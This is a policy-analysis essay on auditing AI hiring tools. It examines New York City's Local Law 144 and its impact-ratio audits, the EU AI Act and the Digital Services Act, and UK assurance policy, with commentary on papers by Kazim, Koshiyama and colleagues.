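All this is a small part of what Kazim and colleagues had proposed.

| | The 2021 proposal | Local Law 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Six measures, across protected characteristics | Impact ratios for sex and race or ethnicity |
| Explainability | Reasons for rejection, depending on the job | Advance notice of what the tool assesses |
| Robustness | Accuracy on new data and after small changes | No test |
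| Privacy | Leaks from the model and unnecessary use of data | Notice of the data collected and how long the employer keeps it |
| What the auditor sees | Data, model and development records | Outputs and demographic data |

The rules require less than Level 3 access because the auditor doesn't need the applications themselves, although the 2024 framework paper assigns the law's audits to Level 4. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing the Audits* that the law doesn't specify a level of access. Cen and Alur add that the rules leave open whether the audit should cover the tool alone or the whole hiring decision.

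### Averages, medians and cutoffs

Impact ratios are easy to calculate for a tool that either selects or rejects each candidate. Many tools give candidates a score instead, and the employer decides what score is high enough. In its first draft of the rules, published in September 2022, the department told auditors to divide each group's average score by that of the group with the highest average. Critics objected that two groups can have the same average and very different chances of getting a high score. In December the department switched to counting everyone above the median score as selected and everyone below it as rejected, and it kept this method in the final rules.

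A single cutoff makes audits easier to compare, but few employers take exactly half of their applicants. Suppose a tool gives the following scores to two groups of 100 people.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the top 50 candidates | 90 | 60 |
| Score of the other 50 | 30 | 30 |
| Average score | 60 | 45 |
| Share above the overall median | 50% | 50% |
| Share above a cutoff of 80 | 50% | 0% |

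Under the median rule the impact ratio is 1.0, a perfect result. Yet an employer who interviews only candidates with scores above 80 will see half of group A and nobody from group B. The discarded rule does better here, giving a ratio of 45 to 60, or 0.75, which is low enough to suggest adverse impact. But its result depends on where the scale starts. If the vendor added 100 points to everyone's score, the ratio would rise to 0.91 without changing anybody's chances.

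Filippi, Zannone and colleagues tested both rules on real candidates in *Local Law 144* (2023). The team, all at Holistic AI, included Koshiyama but not Kazim. A recruitment company supplied scores from ten models, along with the sex and ethnicity of 77,460 candidates. The scores ran from 0 to 100, and the company used a cutoff of 50. Testing each model separately for sex and ethnicity gave 20 comparisons. In 16 of them, the median rule and the company's cutoff gave the same result on whether each group's ratio was below 0.80. The four exceptions all concerned ethnicity.

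| Model and group | Ratio of average scores | Ratio at the median | Ratio at the company's cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, Black candidates | 0.862 | 0.800 | 0.786 |
| Model 2, Asian candidates | 0.931 | 0.799 | 0.912 |
| Model 3, two or more ethnicities | 0.893 | 0.852 | 0.746 |
| Model 5, two or more ethnicities | 0.903 | 0.879 | 0.775 |

In three of these cases, the median rule missed a disparity that appeared at the real cutoff. With Model 2, it flagged a disparity that did not appear there. Only Models 3 and 5 are convincing examples of a missed disparity, because the two ratios for Model 1 are almost the same and happen to fall on either side of 0.80. The ratio of averages missed all three disparities. It also missed a larger one in Model 3, where the ratio for Black candidates was about 0.7 at both the median and the cutoff. The data come from a single company with a cutoff in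 the middle of the scale, and Filippi and colleagues had not expected the median to differ much from that cutoff. A more selective employer might well see bigger discrepancies.

Filippi and colleagues propose two measures that take every possible cutoff into account. One is the average impact ratio over all cutoffs, and the other is the share of cutoffs at which the ratio is at least 0.80. In the invented example above, group B's ratio is 1 until the cutoff excludes three-quarters of all candidates, and 0 after that, so both measures equal 0.75 and would alert the auditor. On the company's data, the average was 0.83 for Model 3 and 0.84 for Model 5, so it missed the same two disparities as the median rule. Where an employer has a fixed cutoff, they recommend testing it directly. This seems the best solution, but a vendor may commission one audit for many employers, each with a different cutoff.

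Even with the right cutoff, an auditor must still decide whether a ratio is worrying. Hilliard and colleagues note that the four-fifths rule is unreliable for small groups and can contradict the two-standard-deviation rule, which tests whether a gap is too large to attribute to chance and which American courts sometimes prefer. If an employer selects five of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio is 0.60, below four-fifths, but chance could easily explain the gap. The ratio is 0.96, well above four-fifths, if an employer with 10,000 applicants of each sex selects 50% of the men and 48% of the women, yet that gap is almost certainly not due to chance.

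### What Kazim and his co-authors think of the law

Hilliard and colleagues call Local Law 144 "certainly a good starting point" but do not think it can prevent bias by itself. One reason is that an auditor who sees only the results cannot tell how developers achieved them. Suppose past recruiters recommended more men than women. Before training a model on those decisions, a developer could relabel some of the recommended men as rejected and some of the rejected women as recommended. The impact ratio might improve, but American law forbids employers to change scores according to a candidate's group, and altering the training data for the same purpose may also be unlawful. An auditor who checked only outcomes would probably report the better ratio and miss the relabelling.

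The required tests also leave out age and disability. Hilliard and colleagues cite iTutorGroup, whose application software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. The company paid $365,000 to settle a case brought by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces workplace discrimination law.

The most serious weakness is how the department's rules define "substantially assist". A tool does this only if its output is the sole factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or can override the rest. An employer who weights the software's score at 40% and two interviews at 30% each needs an audit, but one who uses the same software and weights all three equally does not. Most vendors present their tools as an aid to human recruiters, so many employers can argue that they are exempt.

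Hilliard and colleagues also suspect that some employers would rather pay the fines. The penalty is $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one, with the missing audit and the missing notice counted separately. They imagine an employer that uses a tool for only five days a year. If each day counts as one violation, each failing costs $500 plus four times $1,500, for a total of $13,000, possibly less than an audit. But the law does not make clear what counts as one violation. If every candidate counted separately and the employer assessed 100 people a day, the fines would total about $1.5 million. Vendors often arrange the audits, but only employers are liable for the fines, which further complicates the calculation.

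They prefer the approach of S7623, a New York State bill introduced in 2023. It would require auditors to examine the training data, look for features that act as proxies for protected characteristics, and consider whether the tool measures anything relevant to the job. This approach is much closer to the 2021 proposal. But they doubt that employers would comply more willingly with a law that demands far more disclosure, especially as the bill did not protect trade secrets.

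All four authors list Holistic AI as an affiliation, but they reported no potential conflict of interest. The company sells the audits that the law requires. According to Gerchick and colleagues, it produced about a fifth of the published reports, a share matched only by DCI Consulting. The authors should have declared this interest. To their credit, they admit that the kind of audits their company sells can miss bias.

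### What employers published

Hilliard and colleagues write that, of 391 employers in a compliance study, only 8 posted audit reports and 13 posted notices within the first week of the law. In the study itself, *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators found 18 reports and 13 notices between 24 October and 9 November 2023. The "8" is probably a misprint. The employers had been subject to the law for almost four months by then, which makes the low numbers harder to excuse.

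Still, nobody can calculate a rate of non-compliance from these figures. An employer without a report may be breaking the law, may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their enquiries, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it had stopped using its tools for jobs in New York to comply, so the law had some effect that a count of reports would miss.

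Wright and colleagues found that only nine of 386 published impact ratios were below 0.80, the four-fifths threshold. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fall below this threshold, and some had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. An employer's lawyers might well advise this, because a low published ratio could be used as evidence in a lawsuit. Some reports also left out important results. Wright and colleagues found no impact ratios for race or ethnicity in Holistic AI's audit for the property company Lendlease.

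Gerchick and colleagues later collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. Of these audits, 53% had at least one impact ratio below 0.80. One audit can contain many ratios and is counted if any of them is low, so this result conflicts less with the earlier study than it seems to. Some low ratios may also come from small groups, so the result doesn't mean that half of the tools discriminate.

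Missing data are a more serious problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditors did not know the race or sex of some candidates. Suppose a tool selects 50% of men and 180 of 400 women, or 45%, so that the women's impact ratio is 0.90. Another 100 candidates did not state their sex. If they were all women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 36% and the ratio 0.72. If it selected them all, the ratio would be 1.12. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such bounds for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.80. They acknowledge that this assumption is extreme. When they assumed instead that the missing candidates had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the figure fell to 28%, which still leaves a lot of uncertainty in audits that employers present as proof of fairness.

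The rules allow auditors to use test data if there are not enough historical records, and 16% of the audit reports did so. In one case, the auditors scored imaginary applicants with a random number generator, which can test the auditors' arithmetic but not how the tool treats people. The law requires yearly audits, but Gerchick and colleagues could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

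The law was supposed to help applicants decide where to apply, but it rarely gave them useful information. Even with training and up to 30 minutes per employer, the students in the earlier study often clicked through nearly twenty pages without finding a notice or report. None of the reports they found explained the results well enough to guide a job seeker.

### Enforcement up to late 2026

The department originally relied on complaints, although applicants are unlikely to complain about a tool that the employer has not disclosed. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published in 2025. That December, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, concluded that enforcement was "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller's staff made test calls to report problems,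 and 75% went to the wrong place. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* adds that the department had reviewed 32 companies and found little wrong, whereas the state's auditors identified 17 potential violations. This suggests that poor inspection, as well as loose definitions, helped keep the number of known offenders small. The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

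The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has since gained more money, more staff and a research division under Commissioner Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. In November, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) warned companies to expect tougher investigations and advised them to inventory their automated employment decision tools. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

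Illinois regulates discriminatory AI more directly. Cunningham and Witt (2026) report that since January 2026 its Human Rights Act has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice when they use it. New York City's law penalizes failure to audit or notify, and leaves discrimination itself to other agencies and laws. A better-staffed department can find more employers who have published nothing, but to fine one for not having an audit, it must still show that the software was the main or only factor in the decision, or could override the others. The employer holds much of the evidence for that.

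## His commentary on the EU AI Act and UK policy

Unlike New York City, whose law covers one kind of software, the European Union set out to regulate AI in general, so it first had to decide which systems needed strict rules. Kazim and his co-authors have commented on its proposals for doing so since the early plans. They have also followed policy in the UK, where the government hoped to build trust in AI through standards and audits without a general AI law.

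### Ranking risk by sector

In a February 2020 white paper, the European Commission proposed strict rules for "high-risk" AI only. Koshiyama and colleagues object to one of its criteria, the sector in which a system is used. They argue that if healthcare counts as high-risk, so does a simple chatbot that books appointments, and the cost of compliance may make it uneconomic. They also argue that developers would avoid medical systems that are risky but could save lives.

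This objection isn't strong, because the Commission generally required a use likely to cause significant harm as well as a risky sector. Its example of software that would normally escape regulation was a hospital's appointment scheduling system, which is very similar to the authors' chatbot. The AI Act as adopted doesn't normally treat such a chatbot as high-risk either, although patients must be able to tell that they are talking to a machine. Some systems could save lives, but so can medicines, and regulators test those strictly.

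The authors' criticism of the other criterion, use, is better. They point out that it is unclear how anyone would assess unintended consequences. They propose instead a grid that sorts risks by whether they are technical and whether they are known.

| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Bias, safety, explainability, data protection | Breakdown, the form an attack might take |
| Non-technical | Governance, oversight, lack of training | Loss of trust or reputation, psychological and social effects, loss of skills |

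Technical audits cover known technical risks, and impact assessments cover known non-technical ones. For unknown risks, the authors suggest "red teaming", in which testers play a hostile agent and look for unanticipated weaknesses. The authors propose then monitoring the system on a dashboard with green, amber and red lights.

The grid could help an auditor plan the work, but it can't replace the Commission's criteria because it sorts risks, not systems. A booking chatbot and a program that detects tumours can both break down, leak data or lose the public's trust, so both have entries in every cell. A legislator would still have to decide which of them needs an audit. Koshiyama and colleagues also end up ranking systems. They want a tool that rates a company's application as low-risk and ready to go ahead, medium-risk and in need of more information and some repairs, or high-risk and in need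 of a review before launch. They don't say where the boundaries between these levels should be.

### The draft Act and the compromise text

The Commission published its draft AI Act in April 2021. The draft banned a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities, and imposed extensive duties on the providers of high-risk systems, meaning the companies that develop them or sell them under their own name. It left most other AI almost unregulated. In *EU Proposed AI Legal Framework*, Kazim, Kerrigan and Koshiyama (2021) called the draft a milestone and saw the risk tiers as its core. Their first main point was about innovation, and they asked for a research exemption.

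That November Slovenia, which held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU, circulated a revision known as the Presidency compromise text. According to a Council of the EU note, Slovenia's proposal covered only the first seven articles and three annexes, and France redrafted the rest the following year. In *Proposed EU AI Act—Presidency compromise text*, Kazim, Güçlütürk and colleagues (2022) therefore write much more about definitions and exemptions than about providers' duties. They note a new requirement to disclose the geographical, behavioural or functional setting in which a high-risk system is meant to be used. Nearly all their advice is for legislators rather than companies.

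They welcomed the exemption for research but noted that a company could disguise a product as a research project. They also wanted to exempt small firms below some monetary threshold, so that most start-ups would fall outside the Act. Company size is a bad criterion for a law about risk, since a company with ten employees can sell software that rejects a million job applicants. Four of the eight authors gave Holistic AI as an affiliation and none declared an interest, but this proposal went against the company's commercial interest, because exempt start-ups would have less reason to buy help with compliance. The adopted Act kept the research exemption. It gave small firms simpler paperwork and lower maximum fines, but no general exemption.

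The authors expressed conflicting views on general-purpose systems, which the compromise text largely exempted until somebody used them for a particular purpose. They first welcomed this exemption because they could not see how to assess a system's risk without knowing its use. A few sentences later, they wrote that the main risk was tied to these systems, that someone should monitor them throughout their lifecycle, and that they might be the right point at which to regulate because so many other products derive from them. The second view was the better one. The paper appeared in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT, and the EU later changed its approach. White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025) has separate chapters on the obligations of all providers of general-purpose models and on those of providers whose models pose systemic risk.

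To count as AI under the compromise text, a system had to receive data, infer how to achieve objectives set by people, and produce outputs that influence its environment. Kazim and colleagues thought this could still cover almost any software. They wanted the definition to rest on what distinguishes AI from traditional programs, which other laws mostly cover already. The adopted Act is closer to what they wanted. It dropped the annex of listed techniques, which had included ordinary statistics, and its preamble excludes software that only follows rules written by people. But inference is still the distinguishing feature, and lawyers can dispute what it includes.

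Slovenia also added insurance to the list of high-risk uses. Kazim and colleagues agreed that it belonged there but asked whether the law would now have to name every risky application. They expected that regulators would in practice have to look at the task given to the AI, not merely at whether a process used AI. The final Act keeps a list, which the Commission can amend, and the only kinds of insurance on it are life and health. The Act also takes the task into account by letting a provider argue that a listed system is not high-risk because it performs a narrow procedural task or merely prepares for a human assessment. This exception is not available if the system profiles people, as software that ranks job candidates usually does. A vendor will therefore find it harder in Europe than in New York to avoid the rules by calling its product an aid to recruiters.

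Their strongest criticism concerned national security, which the compromise text excluded entirely from the Act. Each member state would decide what the term meant, so a state might use the exclusion to deploy mass surveillance. The authors thought it ironic that citizens would now have to trust the state under a proposal based on protecting them through procedure and transparency. They conceded that EU laws commonly contain such exemptions but said these are usually narrower. The final Act kept the exclusion.

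Kazim and colleagues had no more success in challenging the ban on manipulation. The revised draft prohibited certain systems that materially distort people's behaviour and are "reasonably" likely to cause harm. The researchers asked what is being manipulated, what counts as harm, and how any of this differs from marketing. The adopted wording requires the harm to be significant and the person's ability to make an informed decision to be appreciably impaired. This narrows the ban, but judges must also interpret "significant" and "appreciably".

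### Who checks a high-risk system

The Act's main check on high-risk systems is the conformity assessment, which establishes before a system goes on sale whether it meets the legal requirements. The requirements cover risk management, data quality, documentation, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They overlap with all four of the framework's risk verticals, though privacy falls mostly under data protection law.

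Kazim and colleagues considered one change to this part of the draft significant. Under the compromise text, AI that is itself a regulated product, or a safety component of one, counts as high-risk if existing law already requires an outside body to assess that product, as it does for some medical devices. They refer readers to *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring* (Mökander, Axente and colleagues, 2021) for how conformity assessments might lead to widespread auditing across Europe. Mökander and colleagues argue that someone has to establish what a system does before anyone can judge whether it is legal. The change survives in the adopted Act, but it creates few new outside assessments because it covers products that already need one.

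For most of the other high-risk systems, the provider may do the assessment itself. These include hiring tools, and *Simplifying software compliance* gives CV-scanning software as a standard example of a high-risk application. The provider checks its own quality management system, checks its technical documentation against the requirements, and verifies that the design process and the plan for monitoring the product match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE mark, and registers the system in an EU database. It must repeat the assessment after any substantial modification. The main exception is biometric identification and similar systems, where the provider needs an outside body unless it has fully applied recognised standards.

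The vendor's self-assessment falls well short of the general third-party audit that Kazim has argued for. But the vendor answers to a regulator, which can demand the documentation, the training data and sometimes the source code. Fines for breaching the high-risk requirements can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, so paying them would rarely be cheaper than complying. The value of the self-assessment will depend mostly on how often regulators ask to see it.

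The EU does require independent audits under another law, the Digital Services Act, which applies to the largest online platforms and search engines. Koshiyama and colleagues place these audits at Level 1, the lowest level of access, because the auditors examine the platforms' processes for reducing risk. They approve of laws that set a minimum level, because then executives without technical knowledge don't have to choose one.

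Level 1 seems too low. The Digital Services Act obliges platforms to give auditors access to all relevant data and premises and to answer their questions, so an auditor would have a legal basis for asking to test a recommendation algorithm. The law also has rules against conflicts of interest, which the framework lacks. An auditor may not have sold the platform other services related to the matters under audit in the previous year, may not audit it for more than ten years running, and may not accept a fee that depends on the result.

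| | Local Law 144 | AI Act (hiring tools) | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses | Independent auditor | The provider | Independent auditor |
| What they examine | Selection rates by sex and race or ethnicity | The system, its documentation and the provider's quality management | How the platform meets its legal duties, including reducing risk |
| When | Every year | Before sale and after substantial changes | Every year |
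| What the public sees | Impact ratios | An entry in a database | The audit report, without confidential parts |

None of these laws combines an independent auditor with a full technical examination of the hiring tool, the approach Kazim and his co-authors proposed for recruitment in 2021.

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Under the original timetable, which *Navigating the EU AI Act* summarises, the high-risk duties were to apply 24 to 36 months later, which meant August 2026 for hiring tools and August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The political mood then changed. HSF Kramer, a law firm, notes that an April 2025 action plan already mentioned simplifying compliance. That November, the Commission proposed a "Digital Omnibus on AI" that would postpone the duties until December 2027 at the latest for hiring tools and August 2028 for AI in products.

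One reason was that the European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards providers were supposed to use, so vendors could hardly assess themselves with confidence. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, also argues that parts of the Act risk locking in particular technologies and business arrangements while the industry keeps changing. Kazim and colleagues had raised a similar concern in 2022 when they asked whether the law would have to list every application.

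### The Information Commissioner's audits

In 2020, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, published the country's first official plan for auditing AI, a draft titled *Guidance on the AI auditing framework*. It covered technical matters, such as assessing a system's impact, and non-technical ones, such as human oversight. Kazim, Denny and Koshiyama (2021) welcomed it in *AI auditing and impact assessment* as a step towards a multi-stakeholder approach to AI governance and a significant milestone in standardising that governance.

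The ICO's final guidance was narrower than an AI ethics audit would need to be. The law firm Wiggin explains in *Information Commissioner's Office publishes Guidance on AI and data protection* that the guidance sets out how compliance staff and engineers should assess risks to people's rights from a data protection perspective, and does not offer generic ethical or design principles. In its later toolkit, *Governance and accountability in AI*, the ICO expects an organisation to record a system's purpose and its most important test criteria in a data protection impact assessment. Kazim has said that such assessments serve only a limited purpose for machine learning, but the ICO can only enforce the law it has. In their paper on the compromise text, Kazim and colleagues raised the same problem for the EU, asking whether one regulator would handle both data protection and AI.

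The ICO has since audited developers and providers of hiring software who agreed to take part. Inside Global Tech's *ICO Audit on AI Recruitment Tools* (2024) reports that the audits covered tools for finding, screening and selecting candidates, but not biometric or generative AI. The ICO found that some tools guessed candidates' sex and ethnicity from their names. A New York auditor who looked only at impact ratios might never learn where the demographic data came from. The ICO does not charge for these audits, which removes one reason to be lenient with a company, but a vendor with something to hide can decline to take part.

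### The National AI Strategy

In September 2021 the British government published a ten-year *National AI Strategy*, promising to make the country a "global science and innovation superpower". In *Innovation and opportunity*, Kazim, Almeida and colleagues (2021) called the strategy a "step-change" in industrial and regulatory policy, but read it mainly as a "signalling" document, meant to show investors and other governments that Britain would put innovation first, supported by a framework of trust.

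In particular, they noticed signals that Britain might adopt looser data protection rules than the EU, including fewer requirements to document how organisations process data and who is accountable for it. They also noticed signals of a move away from the EU's approach to regulation and possibly towards America's. The prospect of less documentation should worry anyone who wants more auditing, because an auditor at Level 1 has only documents to work from, and even one who can query a model needs to know what its developers intended it to do.

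Kazim and colleagues found it unclear whether data would continue to flow freely between Britain and the EU, whether regulating sector by sector was feasible, and who would be legally liable when AI caused harm. They also found that the strategy gave stakeholders no way to take part. They thought it sent useful signals for innovation, but that ethical innovation would be harder and would need a carefully developed framework and appropriate expertise.

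The EU's plans made it harder for Britain to regulate AI differently. The compromise text covered some systems that companies operate outside the EU for clients inside it, and Kazim and colleagues concluded that the Act would in effect be global. British firms with European customers would have to follow EU rules whatever their own government decided. The adopted Act also covers foreign providers if the output of their systems is used in the EU.

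### The assurance roadmap

The AI assurance roadmap is the British document closest to Kazim's programme. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body, published it in December 2021. The Centre proposed an AI assurance industry modelled on accounting and cybersecurity. Companies would buy assurance to protect their reputations and comply with the law, and specialised start-ups and established professional firms would supply it. Regulators could then concentrate on the riskiest or most novel cases. The Centre also called for technical standards, training and eventually accreditation for auditors. It warned of "ethics washing", in which companies have their AI audited selectively to improve their image.

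In *Overview and commentary of the CDEI's extended roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem*, Barrance, Kazim and colleagues (2022) supported the roadmap's general aim but disputed its comparison of AI assurance with accounting and cybersecurity. They wrote that both are mature industries with established rules, and that neither is as broad as AI assurance. They added that AI changes so fast that new techniques may make a standard outdated before it is finished. These are good objections, and they apply equally to Kazim's own case for an AI assurance industry, which relies on the same two comparisons.

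They also argued that, until accreditation exists, an auditor who vouches for a system gives it a kind of "implicit accreditation" and effectively takes on the responsibility if it fails. They wanted auditors and developers to share this risk, but did not propose a way to do so.

They thought companies would share too little about their working systems unless the law required it or the industry's culture changed. They noted that HireVue published a statement explaining its hiring algorithms only after a campaign group had complained to the Federal Trade Commission. They were more hopeful about New York City's law, which they expected would lead employers to audit algorithms used outside the city as well. The small number of reports later published under the law does not support this expectation, although employers may have commissioned audits that they kept private.

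British policy has kept much of the earlier roadmap. In September 2025 the government published a new roadmap, devoted to third-party assurance. It promised a consortium of professional and standards bodies to draft a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework for auditors, with professional certification to follow. The consortium would also work out what information auditors need from developers, a question that the seven levels of access were meant to answer. An £11 million fund would support new assurance techniques.

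The new roadmap does not oblige any company to commission an audit. According to the original roadmap, foreign regulation would create some of the demand, as British firms exported AI to countries with stricter laws. For a British vendor of hiring software, the most important of those laws is the EU's AI Act, which lets the vendor assess itself.
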